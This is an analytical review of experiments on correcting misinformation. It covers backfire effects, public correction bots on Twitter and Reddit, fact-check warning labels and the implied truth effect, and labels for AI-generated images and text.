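Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, reached a similar conclusion about his own finding. He noted that three of the original five experiments had shown no backfire, and that others had overgeneralized from the remaining two to claim that all corrections are counterproductive. He called backfires "extremely rare in practice". By then, he and Reifler had worked with Wood and Porter on a study of a false statement Donald Trump made about crime, in which the correction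 made beliefs more accurate among supporters of both candidates.

Yet false beliefs survive years of correction. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42 per cent of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. He argues that corrections help a little, for a while, and tend not to reach the people who need them. When Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose at once, but it had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. Politicians and partisan media also keep repeating false claims after they are corrected. Before the 2016 election, only 3 per cent of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

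A correction may be only partly effective, even when people remember it. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review chapter, describes how a withdrawn claim can still influence the later judgments of people who remember that it was withdrawn. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Corrections can also make factual beliefs more accurate without changing opinions. Nyhan describes people who accept a corrected fact but interpret it to suit their side, for instance by assigning blame differently.

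Fading and backfiring need different remedies. Suppose a correction cuts belief in a rumour from 40 to 30 per cent, and belief then drifts back to 40. Users were better informed for a few weeks, and the platform would have to repeat the correction to keep that gain. If belief had instead risen to 45 per cent, repeating the correction would make matters worse. Nyhan's evidence is for the first pattern, in which the correction works but its effect fades.

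### What corrected users shared next

These experiments all measured what readers believed, but *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) measured how people behaved after a stranger corrected them in public, and found worse results.

The researchers identified 2,000 Twitter users, with a mix of political views, who had shared at least one of 11 false political stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. One story claimed that Ukraine had given more money to the Clinton Foundation than any other country, and another that Trump had once evicted a disabled veteran for keeping a therapy dog. The researchers then built bot accounts that passed for human, each at least three months old and with at least 1,000 followers. A bot replied publicly to each user's tweet, politely saying that the article might not be true and linking to the Snopes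 page.

According to *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, 1Cademy's study notes on the paper, the bots sent about 114 replies a day for two weeks in early 2020. On most days, many users had not yet received a reply, so they could serve as a comparison. Twitter suspended the accounts after they had sent 1,586 replies, 1,454 of which were delivered. The replies came about 81 days after the original tweets. Users may find a stranger's correction odder and more irritating after that long than within an hour.

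MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* gives rounded figures for the 24 hours after a correction:

| What users shared | Change after a correction |
|---|---|
| Quality of the news sources they retweeted | Down about 1% |
| Partisan slant of their retweets | Up a little over 1% |
| Toxicity of the language in their retweets | Up about 3% |
| The same measures in tweets they wrote themselves | No detectable change |

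No outcome improved, but the changes are small. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, a fall of 1 per cent is one point at most, and the measurements stop after a day. The outcomes concern the user's other posts, so they show a harmful spillover from the correction. The experiment did not measure the correction's direct effect on belief in the debunked story, and the table leaves out followers who may have read the reply and learned from it.

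David Rand, one of the researchers, favoured the explanation that the correction drew people's attention to social matters, such as their embarrassment, and away from accuracy. People take some care over a tweet they write but retweet almost without thinking, which would explain why only the retweets got worse.

Partisan anger explains the results less well. Angry users should have reacted most to a bot from the other party, but the effects were slightly larger when the bot appeared to share the user's politics. Anger should also have made people's own tweets nastier, since they could answer back there. No such change was detected, which is some evidence against this explanation, although an effect of 1 per cent would be easy to miss if users wrote few tweets with political links.

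Embarrassment is harder to separate from inattention because it may itself distract people, as Rand proposed. But a user who has been embarrassed might also retweet strongly partisan material on purpose, to show friends which side they are on. Both accounts can explain why a rebuke from one's own side hurts more. Retweets about sport or celebrities could help distinguish them, because those should become less reliable if the user is distracted but not if the user is signalling loyalty.

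Reminders about accuracy do help when they come without a rebuke. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) summarizes survey and field experiments on Twitter by Pennycook and colleagues in which prompts to think about accuracy improved the quality of the news people later shared. Rand, who was also involved in that work, pointed out that a private prompt accuses no one, whereas the bots questioned a particular tweet in front of the user's followers. Two separate experiments cannot establish that publicity made the difference, because the messages, users and timing also differed.

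No exact replication has settled whether the 2021 result generalizes. The closest large-scale evidence comes from community notes. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports no overall fall in corrected users' misleading posts, and more posting by the accounts with the worst records.

### Bots that answer insults

Researchers have also used public rebukes against abuse. In a 2017 experiment on Twitter, Munger had bots rebuke people who used a racist slur, and those rebuked by an apparently white man with many followers used it less. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues tried a similar approach on Reddit, on a much larger scale and with gentler messages, in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026).

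Their software scanned new comments between November 2019 and April 2020 and identified 26,298 users who had posted a personal insult. It randomly assigned 2,955 of them to receive one reply from a bot, and the rest received nothing. The bot picked from 35 messages of seven kinds, including appreciation for the discussion with a request for civility, confrontation ("Why so many insults?"), apologies, meme jokes and proposals for compromise. The researchers kept the bots out of forums on sport, gaming, mental health and men's rights, where a pilot had suggested they would be unwelcome. They counted insults over the following week.

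The replies did not change the likelihood that a user would post another insult, nor did they reduce the share of users' comments that were insulting. Users who got no reply posted a raw average of 1.14 insults in the next week, slightly fewer than users who got one of the seven kinds of reply, whose averages ranged from 1.17 to 1.28. These differences may well be due to chance, since one user in the control group posted 192 insults.

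A further model, which allowed for how often users had insulted people before, gave a more interesting result. The replies appeared to reduce the number of insults among habitual offenders and to increase it a little among people who rarely insulted anyone. Its coefficients imply the following:

| Insults as a share of the user's comments in the month before | Insults in the next week, compared with no reply |
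|---|---|
| 0% | 6% more |
| 5% | About the same |
| 10% | 7% fewer |
| 20% | 18% fewer |

Hemphill and colleagues conclude that the bots caused no clear backlash, which is fair for users as a whole. But the top row shows a small backfire among the mildest offenders, and a moderator who answered every insult would reply to many such people. Replying only to habitual offenders might avoid this backfire, if the pattern holds up in a new trial. The improvement among habitual offenders is also uncertain, because their insults did not fall as a share of what they posted.

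According to the abstract, which is more optimistic, automated replies reduced the rate of insults and appreciation worked best. Appreciative replies did lower the number of insults from frequent offenders. But users who received one were also somewhat more likely to post at least one more insult, though the evidence for that increase is weak. Apologies on someone else's behalf were associated with a higher share of insults among frequent offenders. With seven kinds of reply and three outcomes, there were 21 comparisons, so about one false positive would be expected by chance. The researchers say they did not design the trial to test the kinds of reply separately, and each group had between 258 and 509 users.

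The trial also had no neutral reply, such as a remark about the weather, so its results cannot separate the effect of being asked to behave from the effect of a stranger joining the conversation. When the researchers tested the software, it missed about 40 per cent of insults. Roughly one in eight of the comments it flagged was not an insult, so some users were reproached without having insulted anyone.

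The bots in both experiments used stock phrases, and Hemphill and colleagues think replies suited to the conversation might do better. Language models can write such replies. *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which bots replied to 28,457 American Twitter users who posted about sport, entertainment and lifestyle. The bots encouraged people to read reliable news and corrected nobody, so the experiment didn't test for a backfire, but it shows that a much larger trial of corrections is feasible. A trial with about fourteen times as many users as Mosleh and colleagues had would give confidence intervals roughly a quarter as wide, if the users' posting habits were similar.

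## Survey experiments on warning labels and unlabelled headlines

Corrections seldom backfire on the claims they address, but warning labels might still raise belief in unlabelled posts. Pennycook and colleagues tested for this implied truth effect in two experiments, one on belief and one on willingness to share.

### "Disputed" tags and belief

For the first experiment, in July and August 2017, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw 24 political headlines, half favourable to each party, laid out like Facebook posts. Twelve were true stories from mainstream outlets, and twelve were false stories that Snopes had debunked. The control group saw no tags. In the treatment group, six of the twelve false headlines carried the tag Facebook used at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".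 Half of this group saw the tags on one set of six and half on the other, so differences between the stories cannot explain the results.

Participants in the control group rated 22.0 per cent of false headlines as accurate. The treatment group rated 18.7 per cent of tagged false headlines and 22.9 per cent of untagged ones as accurate. For true headlines, none of which had tags, the share was 53.0 per cent in the control group and 54.2 per cent in the treatment group. In a regression on the full four-point ratings, rescaled to 0 to 100, the warning effect was −3.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −5.2 to −1.3). The implied truth effect, across true and false headlines together, was +1.1 points (0.5 to 1.8). Both effects are small, and an experiment with a few hundred people would almost certainly have been too small to detect the second.

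The tags lowered belief in concordant false headlines from 25.3 to 21.0 per cent and in discordant ones from 18.7 to 16.4 per cent. Pennycook and colleagues reverse the last two figures, which would mean that the tags backfired on discordant headlines. This looks like a slip, because their regression shows a fall of about 2 points and only the order given here reproduces the overall averages. The implied truth effect did not differ detectably between concordant and discordant headlines, or between supporters of Trump and of Clinton. This pattern is more consistent with readers drawing an inference about fact-checking than with party loyalty.

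The researchers also changed their preregistered analysis. They had planned to average each person's ratings, then learned that this can give misleading results because it ignores differences between headlines. They report that the original analysis leads to the same conclusions, and they registered the new method before the second experiment.

Some participants in the treatment group answered a question about what a missing tag meant. Of these, 21.5 per cent thought that fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines, and about half thought that nobody had checked them yet. Written comments suggested that many people had not noticed the tags or not understood them, which may be why both effects were so small.

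### "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps and sharing

The second experiment, in February 2019, used a much more noticeable label, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. Pennycook and colleagues wanted people who might spread political stories, so of the 2,991 recruits they turned away 1,406 who had no social media account or would never share political content. The final sample was 1,568. Each person saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one on Facebook.

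One group saw "FALSE" stamps on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A second group saw those stamps plus "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the 16 true headlines, and a control group saw no stamps. The instructions said that Snopes had checked three-quarters of the headlines and explained which results would produce a stamp.

| Headlines that participants would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
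|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false headlines | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

The last two rows weight each figure by the number of headlines it covers. With "FALSE" stamps alone, the warning effect was 13.7 points and the implied truth effect on false headlines was 6.4 points. An unstamped headline gained about as much from the stamps on other headlines as a true headline gained from a "TRUE" stamp. Willingness to share false headlines still fell by almost 9 points overall, because most of them carried a stamp. In the first experiment, average belief in false headlines also fell, from 22.0 to 20.8 per cent. Neither experiment therefore found net harm at the share of false headlines it labelled.

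Participants had good reason to trust the unstamped headlines. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 20 of the 32 headlines had no stamp, and 16 of those 20 were true. When asked afterwards, 38.3 per cent of this group said fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. Another 6.3 per cent correctly wrote that the headlines could be either verified or unchecked.

In the group that saw both stamps, 16.0 per cent still said that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, even though a verified headline would have carried a "TRUE" stamp. If a similar share of the other group misread the instructions or answered carelessly, the missing stamps account for about 22 of the 38.3 percentage points. Some people may also have considered the matter only when asked, after they had finished the sharing task. The answers support the proposed mechanism but probably overstate how many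 people reason this way unprompted.

"TRUE" stamps made people less willing to share anything unstamped, perhaps because those headlines seemed inferior to the verified ones. This did little harm in the experiment because most true headlines had a stamp. But if a platform verified only a tenth of its true stories and the effects stayed the same size, this remedy for the implied truth effect would reduce willingness to share true stories from 40.9 per cent to about 36.

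### The break-even coverage

These results allow a rough estimate of how many false posts a platform must label before its warnings do more good than harm. Let W be the warning effect on a labelled false post, S the rise for an unlabelled one, and f the coverage. Averaged over all false posts, the change is

−f × W + (1 − f) × S

This is zero when f = S / (W + S). If r is the spillover divided by the warning effect, S/W, the break-even coverage is

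f = r / (1 + r)

and labels do net harm below it. The coefficients from the first experiment give r = 1.12 ÷ 3.24 = 0.35, and so a break-even coverage of 26 per cent. The false headlines in the second give r = 6.4 ÷ 13.7 = 0.47, and 32 per cent. The table applies both sets of estimates to other levels of coverage:

| False posts with a label | Change in average belief (first experiment) | Change in average willingness to share (second experiment) |
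|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.7 points | +4.4 points |
| 25% | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| 50% | −1.1 | −3.7 |
| 75% | −2.2 | −8.7 |

Pennycook and colleagues put the break-even coverage at one-third. They also say the implied truth effect is roughly one-third as large as the warning effect, but that ratio would put the break-even coverage at about one-quarter. The one-third threshold does fit the sharing percentages from the second experiment.

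The difference between a quarter and a third matters less than the uncertainty in either figure. Treating the first experiment's two estimates as independent gives a rough 95 per cent range of about 12 to 49 per cent for its break-even coverage.

The formula also assumes that S stays the same at every level of coverage. The first experiment tagged half of the false headlines and the second stamped three-quarters, so the top two rows of the table extrapolate well beyond the coverage that participants saw. The Bayesian model implies that the top row exaggerates the harm if users know that labels are rare.

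The formula also assumes that labelled and unlabelled false posts are equally believable and reach equally many people. But *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), a study of Community Notes on X, found that notes appeared on 9.4 per cent of claims that people found implausible and were easy to check, 5.9 per cent of implausible claims that were hard to check, and 4.6 per cent of plausible claims that were hard to check. All three rates are far below 26 per cent, and the claims most likely to mislead people were among the least likely to get a note. Labelling a claim that few people believed also gains little, so the true break-even coverage could be higher than the formula suggests.

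The calculation leaves out true posts, and including them strengthens the case for labels. In both experiments, labelling some false headlines also raised belief in unlabelled true headlines or willingness to share them. Suppose a feed has nine true headlines for each false one, and a platform labels a tenth of the false ones. Based on the first experiment's figures, belief in false headlines would rise by 0.7 points on average, while belief in true headlines would rise by about 1.2 points, across nine times as many headlines. Whether readers are worse off then depends on how the harm from believing a false headline compares with the benefit from believing a true one.

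### An independent test

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, asked the same question independently. The group was Brendan Nyhan, co-author of the original backfire study, and students at Dartmouth College. They ran their experiment in May 2017, two months before Pennycook and colleagues began theirs, and had not seen that work when they registered their plans.

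They recruited 2,994 people on Mechanical Turk. One group saw no headlines, and everyone else read six false headlines about Trump or his opponents and three true ones. Some participants saw four of the false headlines tagged either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". The share of people who thought a false headline accurate was 29 per cent without a tag, 19 per cent with "Disputed" and 16 per cent with "Rated false". These effects are about three or four times as large as the warning effect in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, possibly because participants had already judged the truth of several political statements, which may have made them more wary.

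Clayton and colleagues found no statistically significant implied truth effect. On a scale from 1 to 4, belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points when other headlines carried "Disputed" tags (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11) and by 0.04 when they carried "Rated false" tags (−0.05 to 0.16). These estimates are close to the effect in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, which comes to about 0.03 on the same scale. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was not precise enough to detect an effect that small. Judging by the width of the intervals, they would have needed more than ten times as many participants to have a good chance of finding it.

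Their results matter more for the break-even coverage, because a similar spillover accompanied a much larger warning effect. Taken at face value, their estimates imply a break-even of about 8 per cent for "Disputed" and 11 per cent for "Rated false". The upper ends of the two intervals imply just over 30 per cent, and the lower ends are consistent with no harm at any coverage. On this evidence, a platform that labels a tenth of its false posts could be doing slight good or slight harm. A more forceful label should lower the break-even unless it strengthens the spillover in the same proportion. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, the more forceful label, used in the second experiment, had the larger spillover, but that experiment also measured a different outcome, and its participants were told that Snopes had checked most of the headlines.

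Others have cited this evidence, both for and against the effect, with more confidence than it supports. *Fact-checking works* (2024), an article by Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation in Meta's programme, treats the non-significant result as a reason to doubt that the implied truth effect exists. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, present the effect as established and say that it persists even when participants are told the labelling policy. They rely on Pennycook and colleagues, who did explain the policy in their second experiment. Under that policy, however, most unstamped headlines were true, so a careful reader would have trusted them more after the explanation. In a harder test, researchers would tell participants that checkers examine only one headline in twenty, label that share of the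 headlines, and see whether the effect persists.

The implied truth effect can also distort studies that were not designed to measure it. In the first phase of *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels on the Intents to Like, Comment and Share Posts* (2024), the same participants saw two labelled and two unlabelled false posts, so any difference between the two kinds of post combines the warning effect with the implied truth effect. In Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, comparing stamped with unstamped false headlines would have given a difference of 20.1 points, but the stamps lowered sharing by only 13.7 points compared with the control group. An experiment without a group that sees no labels will therefore tend to overstate how well labels work.

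### When warnings make people doubt true news

Warnings that don't point to any particular story can have the opposite effect, lowering belief in unlabelled headlines. Clayton and colleagues showed some participants general advice on spotting misleading articles, modelled on a message that Facebook placed at the top of users' feeds in April 2017. Among people who saw no tags, the advice lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and belief in true ones by 0.12. The difference between the two falls could be due to chance, so the advice may have made people slightly more doubtful of headlines in general.

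That is a poor trade where most news is true. In a feed with 95 true headlines and 5 false ones, these estimates imply that belief would fall by a total of 11.4 points across the true headlines and 0.4 points across the false ones. Believing something false may do far more damage than doubting something true, but it would have to be nearly thirty times as harmful for the advice to do as much good as harm.

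The general advice seemed to reduce belief in true headlines only when the feed had no "Rated false" tags on specific headlines. Perhaps the tags showed people which headlines to distrust. But Clayton and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, and it needs a second test.

Other experiments have also found that measures against misinformation can lower trust in accurate information. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a study, apparently the one by Hoes and colleagues, in which three strategies reduced belief in misinformation but also made participants more suspicious of authentic information. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (2023) examined whether fact-checking worsens distrust of journalists and the media. In two experiments in Chile with 1,472 participants, it found that fact-checks corrected misperceptions about equally well in every format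 tested, but that this improvement came with a drawback.

According to *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), Freeze and colleagues found that erroneous warnings can reduce trust in accurate content, which researchers call the tainted truth effect. Hameleers and Marquart found the same effect when someone maliciously labels authentic content. This limits how far a platform can counter the implied truth effect by labelling more posts. If it checks posts less carefully to cover more of them, it will put warnings on more true stories.

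In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer tried to avoid general suspicion by changing what the warning said. They showed some of their 1,105 American participants a standard warning about misinformation and others a warning that compared misinformation with the much larger amount of honest information. They found no direct overall effect on people's ability to tell true from false, so this remedy is not yet proven.

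### People who distrust fact-checkers

A fact-checker's warning might be useless for people who think fact-checkers are biased, and might even make a claim more attractive to them. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarizes the largest test of this idea, by Cameron Martel and David Rand. They first asked 1,000 social media users eight questions to measure their trust in fact-checkers. Distrust was more common on the political right, and Republicans who knew more about the news, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills were especially distrustful compared with Democrats.

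Martel and Rand then pooled 21 experiments from 2021 and 2022, with 14,133 Americans from several online survey panels. In ten experiments, participants judged how accurate headlines were, and in the other eleven they said whether they would share them. A randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false headlines, and the control group saw none.

| Participants | Fall in belief in labelled false headlines | Fall in willingness to share them |
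|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.6% | About 25% |
| Lowest possible trust in fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

These percentages are relative to the control group's figures, so a fall of 27.6 per cent would take belief from 30 to about 22 per cent. By the same measure, warnings cut belief by 15 per cent in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment and by 34 to 45 per cent in Clayton and colleagues'. The bottom row describes people with a trust score of zero. Among the quarter of participants with the least trust, labels cut belief by around 20 per cent, according to Reynolds (2024) in *Fact checks work*.

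In the Bayesian model, a warning backfires on readers who think fact-checkers are wrong more often than right. Martel and Rand's results suggest that few people hold that view, even among those who say they don't trust fact-checkers at all. Some of them may object to how fact-checkers choose what to check but accept their verdicts. Others may exaggerate their distrust in surveys to show loyalty to their party. Martel and Rand also suggest that people avoid sharing labelled stories to protect their reputations. That could explain the fall in sharing, but it explains the fall in belief less well, since participants rated accuracy in private.

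Labels still have less effect on distrustful people than on others, which is why the results differ by party. If labels work better on Democrats, as Yaqub and colleagues found for sharing intentions, labelling will leave Republicans believing more false stories than Democrats, even though both groups believe fewer than before. Martel and Rand's pooled figures cover only labelled headlines, so they do not show whether distrust also weakens the implied truth effect.

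A label may work less well on a famous claim than on an obscure headline. Blanchar and Norris (2024), in *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, tested Twitter's "disputed" tags on false claims about the 2020 election, which most Americans had already heard many times. The tags barely affected Biden voters and made third-party voters and non-voters slightly less likely to judge the claims true, but they made the claims seem more truthful to Trump voters with high political knowledge. This direct backfire on labelled posts appeared in one subgroup of one experiment, and backfires of that kind have often failed to replicate. Clayton and colleagues suggest that their headlines were easier to debunk because many participants had not seen them before. Results from obscure headlines may therefore overstate how well labels work on claims that have become part of a party's identity.

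### From a survey to a feed

Because participants were randomly assigned, these experiments are good evidence that labels caused the changes in their answers. But the answers don't measure what the same people would do on Facebook. In the second experiment's control group, participants said they would consider sharing almost 30 per cent of false headlines. Saying they would consider it is a weak commitment, and their friends don't see what they answer in a survey.

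Pennycook and colleagues defend the measure by citing a finding by Mosleh and colleagues that headlines which survey participants say they would share also receive more tweets and retweets. This shows that surveys can predict which headlines are popular, but it is weak evidence that they can measure how much a label changes sharing. Suppose a label lowers average willingness to share a headline from 30 to 16 per cent in a survey, but lowers actual sharing only from 3 to 2.9 shares per 1,000 views. The survey could still rank the unlabelled headlines perfectly by popularity while greatly exaggerating the label's effect.

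Participants in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment and in Clayton and colleagues' experiment were asked about both accuracy and sharing, and neither experiment found a significant effect of tags on sharing. Pennycook and colleagues suspected that rating a headline's accuracy had affected the sharing answer that followed, so they dropped the accuracy question from their second experiment and found large effects. The second design is more realistic in this respect because people scrolling through a feed aren't asked about accuracy before each post.

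Both designs also differ greatly from a feed in other ways. Participants had to respond to every headline, so they were more likely to notice the labels than someone scrolling past. Half or more of the headlines were false, which may have led participants to look for clues about which ones to trust. They also saw the labels in a single sitting. Over months on a platform, users might learn that most false posts never get a label, which would weaken the implied truth effect. They might also stop noticing labels, which would weaken the warning effect too. Surveys also leave out what platforms do with labelled posts, such as showing them to fewer people.

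Platforms' own figures cover real behaviour, but not the effect of warnings on unlabelled posts. Maldita.es cites Meta's report that at least 53 per cent of European users who are about to share a post on Facebook or Instagram decide against it when they see a fact-checker's warning. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway. To measure the implied truth effect, a platform could hide all warnings from a random group of users and compare how often they and everyone else share false posts that never received a label. Pennycook and colleagues urged platforms to measure the effect themselves, because Facebook had made it extremely difficult for outside researchers to run such studies.

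## Experiments on labels for AI-generated content

Platforms and governments now use labels for AI-generated images and text. These labels may also create an implied truth effect. If some pictures in a feed are marked "AI-generated", readers may assume that all the others are real photographs. They may also assume that a post's claim about an unlabeled picture is true, although the labels only indicate whether AI made the picture.

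### Origin labels and truth labels

An origin label describes how an item was made, while a truth label, such as a fact-checker's warning, marks it as false or misleading. An item can need one and not the other. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues tested people on a genuine photograph with a false claim about an unknown species in Chernobyl, and on an AI-generated image with a true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. An origin label would mark only the Lady Gaga post.

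Lawmakers have mostly chosen origin labels. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic output and disclosure of deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people or events. It exempts some standard edits and adapts the disclosure rules for obvious art, fiction and satire, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026). These duties were scheduled to apply from August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of global annual revenue, according to *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026). China's rules, which date from September 2025, go further. They require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata for text, audio, images and video, and they penalize people who remove labels or put them on human-made work. A missing label should therefore be weaker evidence that a picture is human-made in Europe than in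 China, because some AI-made pictures may lawfully appear in Europe without a visible label.

In practice, the absence of an AI label is weak evidence on any platform that content was not AI-generated. LeeYouk cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded files containing standard hidden signals of AI origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of them. Only 33 per cent of the deepfakes that experts had identified in the audit's sample carried a platform's label. Anyone can remove hidden metadata by taking a screenshot, and people who run their own image generator need not add it.

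### A test with true and false claims

In April 2025 Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people online, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Everyone saw the same 24 posts, each with an image and a caption. Twelve posts had human-made images and twelve had AI-generated ones, and half the claims in each group were true. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

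A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the words "AI-Generated" on all twelve AI images. A third group saw labels that were wrong a third of the time, so four of the twelve AI images had no label and four of the twelve human-made images had one. The researchers told both label groups that the platform had a system for labelling images that AI might have made.

The labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images by 2.8 percentage points. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9 per cent of the time with labels and 82.1 per cent without. But the label groups were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Belief in true claims with human-made images did not change detectably.

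The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply roughly the following levels of belief for a typical participant and a typical post:

| Claim and image | No labels | All AI images labelled | A third of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 37% | 35% |

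All three changes were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the two label groups and compared them with the control group (p ≤ 0.002). With correct labels, belief in false claims fell for AI images by about as much as it rose for human-made ones, and belief in true claims with AI images fell by about twice as much. The label groups were slightly worse than the control group at telling true claims from false ones (0.41 against 0.47 on a standard measure), though this difference was barely statistically significant.

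Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that participants took the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true. They also offer another explanation for the rise in belief in false claims with real photographs: the labels may have drawn attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as using a photograph out of context. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not show that relying on the label would be a mistake on a real platform. The researchers balanced the posts so that claims with AI images were as likely to be true as claims with real photographs, and they created the true claims with AI images by rewriting the captions of false posts. If most news posts with AI images in a real feed were false, a reader who distrusted labeled posts would often be right.

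Results from the third group suggest how people respond to AI images that escape labelling. Belief in false claims with AI images averaged about 16 per cent in this group, although two-thirds of those images had labels. If the labels held belief to 12 per cent, as they did in the second group, belief in false claims with unlabelled AI images must have been about 24 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in the control group. That would be a sizeable implied truth effect. But the wrong labels elsewhere in the feed may instead have made people trust all the labels less.

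Participants were aware that labels could be missing. In the group with perfect labelling, 67 per cent said they had noticed AI images without a label, although there were none. The question itself may have prompted this answer. About three-quarters of those who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

### Does the label change what people believe?

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes a larger project, with two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made people less likely to believe the posts and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true.

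Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found no such effect in *It Works When It Works*. In their experiment on political images, labels convinced people that humans had played a smaller part in making an image, whether or not AI had made it. The labels did not change how truthful people thought the images were, or whether they intended to engage with them. These participants apparently judged an image's truth separately from its origin. Differences in the posts or in the wording of the questions might explain why people in other experiments did not, but nobody has tested that directly.

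*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* has the best sample of these experiments. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 adults in Britain in mid-2024. They used a panel recruited through randomly chosen addresses, whereas most experiments in this field rely on people who sign up for online surveys. Each person read a text article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

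The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 per cent of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in learning more about the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation online. The label's effects were no more negative for a one-sided article than for a balanced one.

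Before reading the article, half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news. Wang and colleagues expected this to make the label more damaging, but it reduced the damage. The label may work partly by surprising readers, in which case its effect on perceived accuracy should shrink as people get used to AI-written text. Only about half of those asked had heard more than a little about generative AI at the time, so this estimate of the effect may already be out of date.

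Labels seem to have even less influence on opinions. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policies, including geoengineering and drug imports. Some participants read that an expert AI model wrote the message, some read that a human policy expert wrote it, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly affect that shift, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share, although 92 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. The word "expert" may have offset some of the distrust that a plain AI label provokes.

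### Unlabelled images in a partly labelled feed

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their experiment to measure spillover. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. In two of the three groups, a random three of the six AI images carried a label. One group's label read "AI-generated". The other's read "Misleading" and added that the post contained AI-generated media. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. On a scale from 0 to 100, the results were:

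| Images | Change in perceived authenticity |
|---|---|
| AI images labelled "AI-generated" | −9.1 |
| AI images labelled "Misleading" | −9.3 |
| All unlabelled images | +1.9 |
| Real photographs | +2.4 |
| Unlabelled AI images | +1.1 (not significant) |

The rise for unlabelled images, which the researchers call an implied authenticity effect, is about a fifth as large as the labels' direct effect. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 3.1 points. The last two rows matter more for assessing harm. Most of the rise came from real photographs of real events, where greater belief is an improvement. The estimate for unlabelled fakes is smaller and could be zero, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say they had too few participants to tell whether the effect differs between the two kinds of image.

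Other results on spillover are mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In a follow-up study, Sanderson and colleagues found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images, which they attribute to two opposing reactions. Seeing labels led people to infer that an unlabelled image was human-made, but also made them more suspicious of images in general. If so, the overall effect on a platform could go either way, depending on which reaction is stronger among its users. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment on AI labels for headlines in which Altay and Gilardi found no spillover.

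The most direct test would randomly assign people to feeds in which different shares of the AI images carry a label, say 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and compare how much they believe the unlabelled ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues kept the share at half. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study comes closer, since a smaller share of AI images was labelled for its third group than for its second, but the third group also saw false labels on human-made images.

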